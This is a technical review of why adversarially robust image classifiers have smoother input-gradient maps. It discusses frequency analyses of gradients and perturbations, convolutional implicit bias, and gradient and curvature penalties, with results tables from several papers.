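$$f(x)=\sum_q \phi(x_q-0.5),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_q}=\phi'(x_q-0.5).$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function and $x_q$ is the brightness of pixel $q$. Suppose the input is a row of 100 pixels that brightens steadily from black to white. If $\phi$ is ReLU, its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a brightness of 0.5. This kink in the function produces a sharp edge in the gradient map, which is 0 across the dark half of the row and 1 across the bright half.

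Now replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version of it:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z;\beta)=\frac1\beta\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply SoftPlus bends, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of about $4.4/\beta$. With $\beta=10$, that range is 0.44 in brightness, which spans 44 pixels of the row, so the gradient map changes gradually.

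This works only because brightness changes steadily along the row, so a spectrum over brightness reappears as a spectrum over position. If we shuffle the 100 pixels, the map becomes a random sequence under either activation, with its energy spread over all image frequencies.

Mehrpanah and colleagues generalise this to trained networks with a theorem about the tail of a spectrum, meaning how fast the power falls as frequency rises. In a heavy tail, it falls slowly. For data in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, they conclude that the tail of the network's spectrum over pixel values is proportional to the tail of the spatial spectrum of its input gradient.

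1. Write the trained network as a sum of kernels centred on the training images, $f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,k(x,x_i)$. This relies on the neural tangent kernel of the previous section. Earlier work found that kernel to be close to the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between two inputs.
2. Keep only one training image $x_t$, on the ground that more of them would change the size of the tail but not its rate of decay.
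3. Treat the training image and the image to be explained, $x_e$, as continuous brightness profiles along a spatial position $\tau$. Assume that the profiles cross somewhere, so that $\Delta(\tau)=x_t(\tau)-x_e(\tau)$ is zero at some position $\tau^*$.
4. Near the crossing, approximate the difference by a straight line, $\Delta(\tau)\approx a(\tau-\tau^*)$. Position and pixel value are now the same variable up to the scale $a$, and the spatial power spectrum of the gradient decays like $\omega^2\,|\hat k(\omega)|^2/a^2$.

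The factor $\omega^2$ again comes from differentiation. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at $\Delta=0$, and its Fourier transform falls as $1/\omega^2$. The power in the gradient map therefore falls as $\omega^2/\omega^4=1/\omega^2$, so each doubling of the image frequency cuts the power to a quarter. With a Gaussian kernel, which has a rounded peak, the power falls faster than $1/\omega^n$ for any $n$.

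### How much the proof covers

Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theorem describes high frequencies and may fail at frequencies near zero. The derivation treats space as continuous, although images are made of pixels. They advise caution about depth, because kernel theory gives counterintuitive results there. They also assume that a network trained on spatially correlated images will learn spatially correlated features, which they call intuitive but have not proved. Finally, their assumptions exclude sharp changes such as the edges of objects.

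Much of the argument depends on that unproved assumption. Fisher's discriminant shows how it can fail, because the learned weights emphasise fine detail even though the inputs are ordinary photographs with strongly correlated pixels. Without the assumption, a noisy gradient map is not evidence that the function oscillates.

The third step contains a further difficulty. It applies the kernel to one position at a time, as the pixel-by-pixel model does, although the paper defines such kernels through the distance between two whole inputs. For a Laplace kernel of the Euclidean distance between images, the gradient is

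$$\nabla_x e^{-\lVert x-x_t\rVert} = -\,\frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_t\rVert}}{\lVert x-x_t\rVert}\,(x-x_t).$$

This gradient map is the difference between the two pictures, multiplied by a number. A Gaussian kernel gives the same difference multiplied by another number, so with a single training image, the sharpness of the kernel doesn't affect the map's pattern. With many training images, the map is a weighted sum of difference pictures, and it looks noisy only if the weights cancel most of the smooth content. The sharpness of the kernel could well influence those weights, but a proof with one training image cannot show how.

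The conclusion is easier to believe for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same filter and activation at every position, so its response varies gradually across a smooth region of the image. Where the response crosses zero, ReLU switches the gradient on or off abruptly, as in the row of 100 pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues' proof doesn't use this structure, because it is based on the general tangent kernel rather than the convolutional version.

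### Expected frequency

To test the theorem, Mehrpanah and colleagues summarise each gradient map in one number, which they call the expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

$S(\omega)$ is the spatial power spectrum of the map, averaged over directions. Before the Fourier transform, the pixel derivatives are replaced by their ranks, which discards the size of the gradient. $S$ is also normalised to sum to one, so the expected frequency is an average image frequency weighted by power. A map with three quarters of its power at 2 cycles and one quarter at 10 has an expected frequency of $0.75\times2+0.25\times10=4$.

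A map with all its power at 4 cycles has the same expected frequency but no tail. The expected frequency can therefore rise because of changes in the middle of the spectrum, which the theorem does not cover. Several of the measured spectra do have bumps at middle frequencies, and some also jump at the highest ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that the jump comes from the network's reliance on object edges, which the proof does not account for.

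### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Nobody can compute the full spectrum of an image classifier, so the experiments had to change it indirectly. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that smoothing the activation function makes the tangent kernel smoother, which gives the network a lighter spectral tail. Smoothing ReLU with a Gaussian has the same effect on the kernel as adding independent noise to the signals a unit receives from two images. ReLU's kernel is sharp only where the correlation between these signals reaches 1, and the noise keeps the correlation below 1 even when the images are identical. The researchers use SoftPlus as a convenient approximation to the smoothed ReLU.

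They trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network), and varied only $\beta$. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Image size | Depth | Validation accuracy at which training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | 3 | 80% |
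| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 4 | 70% |
| Imagenette | 112 × 112 | 5 | 60% |
| Imagenette | 224 × 224 | 5 | 60% |

With ten random seeds per dataset, the expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on average in all four settings, and the spectra of sharper networks had heavier tails. Individual runs varied noticeably, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the initial weights. The effect is moderate. In the plots for each dataset, all the values lie within a factor of two. In a separate comparison on Imagenette, a ReLU network scored 0.390 and a SoftPlus network with $\beta=0.9$ scored 0.202 on the same scale, averaged over 1,000 images. (The paper also uses changes in this number as a proxy for an "explanation gap" between a network and a smoother surrogate.)

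The accuracy limits make the comparison fairer, because ReLU networks train faster and would otherwise have been more accurate. But they also leave the networks much less accurate than classifiers usually are on these datasets. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit on Imagenette and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the trend remained but was less clear. The smoother networks were now also less accurate, so differences between the maps could partly reflect what each network had learned.

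Other changes to the network give a mixed picture:

- Batch normalisation made the tail considerably heavier, and skip connections made it slightly heavier. ReLU still had a heavier tail than SoftPlus in each case.
- Depth made little difference, as kernel theory predicts.
- Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect. One would expect such noise to encourage a smoother function, so this result fits poorly with the theory, although the paper gives neither the noise level nor the measurements.
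- In a vision transformer, the order reversed. A version with ReLU had an expected frequency of 0.239, and a version with GELU, a smooth activation, had 0.248. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers correspond to a different kind of kernel.

The experiments show that a smoother activation gives a smoother gradient map in plain convolutional networks. They support the theorem less directly, since nobody measured the function frequencies of the trained networks. The closest check was on the empirical tangent kernel, whose eigenvalues decayed as the argument about activations requires. SoftPlus also changes the gradient calculation itself. Backpropagation multiplies the signal at each unit by the slope of the activation, which is always 0 or 1 for ReLU and varies continuously for SoftPlus. This local effect could make the map smoother even if the network's overall spectrum barely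 changed.

Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't measure adversarial robustness in the main paper or its appendices, so we don't know whether the networks with smoother maps were harder to fool. The theory doesn't settle this either. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of SoftPlus approaches one half everywhere in a bounded range, and the network becomes almost linear. It would then have almost no high function frequencies, but it could still be fragile, as linear classifiers can be.

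### Noise from the architecture

High image frequencies can also enter the gradient map without any learning. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the noise in a ResNet-50's gradient map to max-pooling, which shrinks an internal feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the gradient goes to the position that held the largest value and the other positions receive zero, which creates a chessboard-like pattern.

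Muzellec and colleagues tracked the gradient's spectrum through the layers and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, produced much less high-frequency power. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend.

Max-pooling puts kinks in the function, so this finding is compatible with the idea that sharp transitions in a function appear as fine detail in its map. The full spectral explanation attributes the noise to structure that a standard model learns and a robust model does not. The finding is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because the patterns appear even in an untrained network, and the strided convolution produces its pattern without kinks. If a robust model with the same pooling and strides has a clean map, its weights must somehow suppress a pattern that the architecture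 tends to create.

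## Which image frequencies adversarial perturbations use

Adversarial perturbations give a second way to measure the image frequencies in an input gradient. The perturbation from a one-step $\ell_2$ attack is a multiple of the loss gradient $g=\nabla_x L$, so the perturbation and the gradient have the same spectrum up to a scale factor.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that the sign step of an $\ell_\infty$ attack moves some of the gradient's low-frequency content into high frequencies. Suppose the gradient along a row of 32 pixels is a sine wave with 4 cycles. Its sign is a square wave that alternates between four pixels at +1 and four at −1, with 85% of its power at 4 cycles and 15% at 12 cycles.

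Taking the sign of the gradient also amplifies faint noise. Suppose a tenth of the pixels belong to an object and have a derivative of 1, while the rest have derivatives of 0.01 with random signs. The noisy pixels hold 0.09% of the gradient's energy but 90% of the energy of its sign. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation would look like static even though the gradient map shows a clean object.

PGD further complicates the relation between the perturbation and gradient spectra because each step follows the gradient at a new point. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, compared the two spectra in linear networks, whose gradient is the same at every input. They expected the perturbations to be proportional to the weights but found correlations below 1. They suggest that an attack can change the network's answer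 using only some of the available directions. The sign step would also lower the correlation. A perturbation spectrum is therefore indirect evidence about the gradient map, and with $\ell_\infty$ attacks it tends to overstate the high frequencies.

### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how sensitive classifiers are to each image frequency in turn:

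1. Take a wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ with a single frequency and a Euclidean norm of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed size $v$ and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel of a test image.
3. Repeat this for many images and plot the error rate at position $(i,j)$, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The result is a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, with $v=4$ and 1,000 test images, the standard model was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. An adversarially trained model and a model trained on images with added Gaussian noise were both much more robust at the higher frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues used random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

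A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was also sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Certain single waves with a norm of 24 cut its accuracy below 10%, although a person could still recognise the object.

The waves in a heat map are much larger than typical adversarial perturbations. Spread over one 32 × 32 colour channel, a norm of 4 changes a typical pixel by about 32 of 255 brightness levels, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to 8 levels per pixel. The waves are also fixed in advance, without using the model's gradient. A heat map therefore shows how an arbitrary disturbance at each frequency affects a model, and an attacker could do more damage with a smaller perturbation.

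### The spectra of the attacks themselves

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image, subtracted the clean image from the perturbed one, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes over the successful attacks. Perturbations against the standard model were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained model were concentrated at low frequencies and had a spectrum resembling that of natural images.

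A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies can be described as "mostly high-frequency" for two reasons. First, natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Because their amplitude falls as $1/q$, as noted earlier, a flat perturbation is about 16 times as strong relative to the image at 16 cycles as it is at 1 cycle. Second, there are more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. A 32 × 32 spectrum has 1,024 components, of which only 256 are in the central 16 × 16 block, so a flat spectrum has three quarters of its energy outside that block.

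Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, also found that adversarial perturbations for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were mainly low-frequency. Keeping only the central 16 × 16 block of each input's spectrum lowered the network's clean accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.2%, so the network made little use of fine detail.

Yin and colleagues connected the shift to interpretability. Some methods for visualising what a network has learned optimise an image at low frequencies because this produces more meaningful pictures. Yin and colleagues suggested that adversarially trained models might similarly have meaningful gradients because those gradients are biased towards low frequencies. This conjecture is an early form of the spectral explanation.

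### What the shift costs

Relying on low frequencies makes a model more vulnerable to disturbances at those frequencies, such as a reduction in contrast. Yin and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues' own models show a smaller loss when averaged over five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

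| Test images | Standard model | Trained with Gaussian noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |

Both kinds of training help models handle noise and blur, which mainly alter high frequencies, but make them worse at handling fog and contrast changes, which mainly alter low frequencies.

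Frequency doesn't fully explain these results. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the severest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two disturbances with the same average spectrum can evidently affect a model very differently, presumably because the average magnitudes don't capture how the waves line up to form a pattern.

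High frequencies help standard models classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images from which they had removed nearly everything except the finest detail. The remaining detail was almost invisible to people, but the models still reached 50% accuracy.

### Dependence on the dataset

CIFAR-10 is unusual. Maiya and colleagues compared it with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They attacked each image $x$ with PGD and differentiated the largest logit with respect to the perturbation $\delta$. Because the model receives $x+\delta$, this derivative is the input gradient at the attacked image. They applied the discrete cosine transform to this gradient and averaged the results over the validation images. The transform is a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves.

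In the standard CIFAR-10 model, the gradients were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them towards low ones. In the standard TinyImageNet and ImageNet models, they were already concentrated at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern with a different architecture (VGG-16) and with $\ell_2$ attacks. They also trained new models on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, and concluded that the difference from CIFAR-10 came from the dataset, not the image size.

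Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the standard model was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, while the robust model was more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. On the other two datasets, both models showed the same overall trend across frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies.

The datasets also differ in how much information their low frequencies carry. Maiya and colleagues divided 64 frequencies into four equal bands and randomly deleted parts of one band during training. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. An attack on a CIFAR-10 model may use high frequencies because the model learned to rely on them.

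These results need not conflict with Yin and colleagues' heat map for ImageNet, which shows sensitivity at nearly all frequencies. The heat map records whether a large wave of a given frequency causes an error, while the gradient shows where a small change has the most effect. A large enough wave can cause an error even at frequencies where the gradient is weak. Maiya and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of their spectra for display, so the pictures show which frequencies are stronger but not by how much.

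### The effect of small convolution kernels

The dataset determines which frequencies are useful, but the architecture can influence which of them a network learns. A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, and its architecture affects which solution gradient descent reaches, an influence called implicit bias. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), the published version of the 2020 preprint, Caro, Ju and colleagues argue that convolutions bias networks towards high image frequencies.

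They begin with linear networks, which compute $f(x)=\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ combines the weights of all $L$ layers and is also the gradient map. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) had proved that training leads to different solutions depending on the layers:

- With fully connected layers, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$.
- With convolutions whose kernels are as wide as the image, it finds the solution with the smallest $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$.

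For $L=2$, the second quantity is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. Minimising it favours solutions that use few frequencies, but the theorem doesn't establish whether those frequencies are high or low.

Practical networks use small kernels, often 3 × 3 pixels. Caro and colleagues apply the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a small region must have a broad spectrum. A kernel as wide as the image can pass a single low-frequency wave and block everything else, but a three-pixel smoothing kernel with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 passes half the amplitude of a wave at half the maximum frequency. Caro and colleagues state a theorem that, in linear networks, smaller kernels lead to more high-frequency energy in $\hat\beta$.

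The uncertainty principle makes it hard for any one layer with small kernels to exclude high frequencies, but it doesn't by itself make a network prefer them. Two of these smoothing kernels in sequence pass only a quarter of the same wave, so a deep network with small kernels can be very smooth if training produces suitable weights.

The experiments provide stronger support. Caro and colleagues measured the half-power frequency, below which half of a spectrum's energy lies, for the perturbations and the weights (or the gradient map, for nonlinear networks). On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, half-power frequencies were higher for networks with small kernels than for networks with full-width kernels. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did not follow this pattern, which they attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information in those images.

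A further test on greyscale CIFAR-10 varied the kernel width from 3 to 32 pixels. The high-frequency share of the perturbations' energy decreased as the kernels widened, and the effect was stronger in networks with three hidden layers than in those with one.

Caro and colleagues also hid a signal for the correct class in every CIFAR-10 image, at low, middle or high frequencies, and checked which linear networks learned to use it. One was a locally connected network, which has small kernels but learns separate weights for each position. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks with three hidden layers.

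| Network | No signal | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-kernel convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |

Every network detected the low-frequency signal, but only the network with small, shared kernels fully used the other signals. The high-frequency signal was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match the smaller amount of fine detail in natural images.

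This result matters for the spectral explanation because the networks in the table are all linear and, like the chessboard model, have no high function frequencies to remove. The architecture alone changed which image frequencies they learned to use, and so changed the gradient map.

Among pretrained ImageNet models, adversarial perturbations had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional networks, lower frequencies for hybrid models, and the lowest for vision transformers. Vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, had lower-frequency perturbations when the patches were larger. But models with lower-frequency perturbations were not more robust. Ortega Caro and colleagues write in their preprint's abstract that larger kernels or transformers reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The published abstract omits the quoted phrase.

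### Whether attacks follow what the network uses

If data and architecture determine which frequencies a network uses, attacks may simply target those frequencies, whether they are high or low. Basile and colleagues looked for this connection with their frequency maps, which pick out the Fourier components that a classifier needs for its answer. A map $M$ holds one trainable value between 0 and 1 for every component of an image $x$, and the classifier receives the filtered image

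$$x_F=\mathrm{Re}\,\mathcal F^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal F x).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two arrays, and a penalty during training pushes the values of $M$ towards zero. One map preserves the correct answer for the clean image, and a second map, trained on the adversarial version, preserves the wrong answer.

Basile and colleagues compared the two sets of maps using a measure based on intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe a dataset. Two datasets that share information need fewer variables together than the sum of what each needs alone. For three attacks on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation by this measure was 0.60 to 0.66. On Imagenette, it was 0.56 to 0.63 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. A linear measure gave 0.19 to 0.30, so the relation is mostly nonlinear.

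The correlation fits the idea that attacks target the frequencies a network uses. However, a clean image and its adversarial version are almost identical, so the maps fitted to them may resemble each other simply because of what the image contains. Basile and colleagues found similar correlations for $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 8/255, which is compatible with either interpretation. The correlation doesn't imply that the shared frequencies are high in either case.

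### Measurements from 2026

Among recent results, attacks on CLIP rely most heavily on high frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that low-pass filtering barely changes CLIP's internal representation of clean images, or of images with random noise, but greatly changes that of adversarial images. The attacks therefore depend on the middle and high frequencies that the filter removes. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255.

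The same paper reports that middle and high frequencies hold 89% to 95% of the gradient energy in four versions of CLIP. Whether this shows a preference for those frequencies depends on where the low band ends, which the table of results does not specify. If it ends at a radius of 40 cycles, the default setting of the paper's own filter, the low band covers 10.0% of the components of a 224 × 224 spectrum and 4.5% of a 336 × 336 one. The measured low-frequency shares of gradient energy are similar, at 9.8% to 11.0% for the three versions with smaller inputs and 5.2% for the version with 336 × 336 inputs. With that boundary, CLIP's gradient energy would be spread almost evenly over all frequencies, much like the perturbations that Yin and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.

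Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, had no comparable weak band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, PGD attacks on 400 examples with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 79.00% of the time at low frequencies, 82.25% at high frequencies and 81.25% without any restriction. The low and high results differ by 13 examples. The budget probably explains part of the contrast with CLIP, where the bands differed most clearly below 4/255. When a budget is large enough for nearly any attack to work, success rates cannot show which frequencies are more efficient.

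A direct comparison of gradients supports the architectural account. In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) measured the ratio of high- to low-frequency gradient energy on ImageNet and found 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. High frequencies therefore held 64% of the energy in the convolutional network and 47% in the transformer. These figures depend on where the boundary between high and low frequencies is set, so they are more useful for comparing these two models with each other than with CLIP.

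### How much of the fragility is at high frequencies

An energy share can be converted into an estimate of how much protection the removal of high frequencies could provide. For a small $\ell_2$ perturbation confined to low frequencies, the best step follows the low-frequency part of the gradient. If that part holds a fraction $s$ of the gradient's energy, the loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{s}\,\lVert g\rVert_2 .$$

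The attacker therefore needs $1/\sqrt s$ times the original budget to raise the loss by the same amount. The table applies this factor to the 2026 measurements.

| Model | Low-frequency share of gradient energy | Budget needed with low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 1.7 times |
| ViT-B/16 | 53% | 1.4 times |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11% | 3.0 times |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336 × 336 inputs | 5% | 4.4 times |

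The same numbers apply to a hypothetical model that has lost the high-frequency part of its gradient and kept the rest. Such a model would be only modestly harder to fool. This estimate is rough because real attacks take many steps and often use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and CLIP's eightfold difference between low- and high-frequency attacks is larger than the linear calculation gives.

Adversarial training protects a CIFAR-10 network more than removing high frequencies would. In Basile and colleagues' tests, PGD with a budget of only 1/255 fooled a standard ResNet-20 on 69% of images. With a budget eight times as large (8/255), 20-step PGD fooled Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-20 on only about 44% of the images it had classified correctly. If the standard network's gradient energy is spread evenly across frequencies, as the perturbations in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10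 model were, removing all frequencies outside the central 16 × 16 block would only double the budget an attacker needs.

High image frequencies are therefore often the easiest to attack, especially in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they account for only part of the fragility. To remove the rest, adversarial training must also weaken the model's response to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues' results on ImageNet and TinyImageNet fit this, since adversarial training made those models more robust at both low and high frequencies.

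## What adversarial training does to the input gradient

Adversarial training can weaken a network's response at every image frequency because, to a first approximation, it limits the size of the whole input gradient. As the first section explained, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\delta\cdot g$, where $g=\nabla_x L(x)$ is the loss gradient. The largest value of $\delta\cdot g$ over all perturbations of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of $g$, written $\lVert g\rVert_*$, so

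$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_* .$$

The dual norm is $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) used this approximation to derive a family of gradient penalties. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024), the remainder it omits shrinks faster than the budget.

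The choice of attack norm affects which gradients adversarial training penalizes most. Suppose two gradients on a CIFAR-10 image both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, but one has a single non-zero entry and the other spreads its magnitude evenly over all 3,072 values. To first order, an $\ell_2$ attack increases the loss by the same amount in both cases. An $\ell_\infty$ attack increases it about 55 times as much with the second gradient, because that gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, compared with 1 for the first.

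Neither norm depends on image frequency. Shuffling the entries of a gradient map can turn a smooth picture into static without changing its $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm. A chessboard gradient therefore gets the same penalty as a uniform one of the same magnitude. If robust models have spatially smoother maps, the smoothness must come from the data, the architecture or the remainder.

### How much the gradient shrinks

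In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of publicly available models' loss gradients on 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Architecture | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 |

The norm of the input gradient is 50 to 100 times smaller in the robust models. Within each model, it is also smaller on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack than on images that did not.

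A small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, however. Under PGD, the standard ResNet-50 classified only 0.25% of the images correctly, and its gradient norm on those images averaged just 0.03. Under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, its accuracy was 0.00%. The gradient on those images was probably too small for PGD to use, although the network was still vulnerable.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) explains why the norm is large to begin with. Consider one output unit connected to $d$ pixels. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is about $d\times1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues prove that the norm grows the same way at initialisation for most common architectures. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images multiplies $d$ by 49 and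 the norm by about 7. In their experiments the growth persisted after ordinary training but weakened under strong regularisation. They also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and suggest that networks may revert to gradients like those at initialisation away from the training images.

### Training on the penalty alone

If the first-order term accounts for the effect of adversarial training, adding the same term to ordinary training should give similar robustness. Early evidence was unfavourable, as Ross and Doshi-Velez found that different images fooled their penalised and adversarially trained networks. But the two defences were not first-order equivalents, because the penalty used the squared $\ell_2$ norm while the attack was $\ell_\infty$. The attack budget of 0.3 was also very large. On digits with brightness from 0 to 1, it lets every pixel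 change by nearly a third of the full range, so a linear approximation is unlikely to hold.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, and compared it with adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
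|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\ell_1$ gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised model was trained without perturbed images and used about 60% of the computation of adversarial training, yet it reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255. The gap between the two widens as the perturbation budget grows, as one would expect if the remainder becomes more important.

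Much of this success depends on the activation function. The same researchers replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives. The table again gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
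| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Minimising the penalty requires predicting how the input gradient will respond to a change in the weights. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so these predictions are unreliable. The collapse in clean accuracy also suggests that the optimiser failed to fit the objective at all. Earlier researchers who tested gradient penalties on ReLU networks may therefore have underestimated how well the penalties work. Using a smooth activation in adversarial training itself added only one or two percentage points of robust accuracy.

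### Reduced curvature

The main part of the remainder is curvature. To second order,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each eigenvalue of $H$ measures how fast the gradient changes along one direction in input space.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained ResNet-18 networks normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then fine-tuned them on adversarial images. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero between its kinks, they estimated curvature from how much the gradient changes over a finite distance. At 100 test images, the curvature eigenvalues were much smaller after fine-tuning.

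Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy against a single gradient step with a budget of 4/255, and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD with the same budget. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. A single step is nearly as effective as 20 when the gradient hardly changes within the budget.

Curvature also brings errors closer. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the network makes a mistake, and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the gradient points along the corresponding eigenvector, the distance to the nearest error in the quadratic approximation is

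$$r = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}}-1\right).$$

This is a lower bound for other gradient directions. With $\lVert g\rVert_2=c=1$, the distance is 1 with no curvature, 0.5 when $\nu=4$ and 0.25 when $\nu=24$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the change in the gradient between nearby inputs, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. On CIFAR-10, under PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for standard training. In a wider network, accuracy was 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training.

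This result seems to conflict with earlier sections, where linear classifiers were fragile despite having no curvature. The two findings are probably compatible because ordinary training makes the network confident on its training images, so the loss gradient there is already small, and low curvature keeps it small throughout the neighbourhood around each image.

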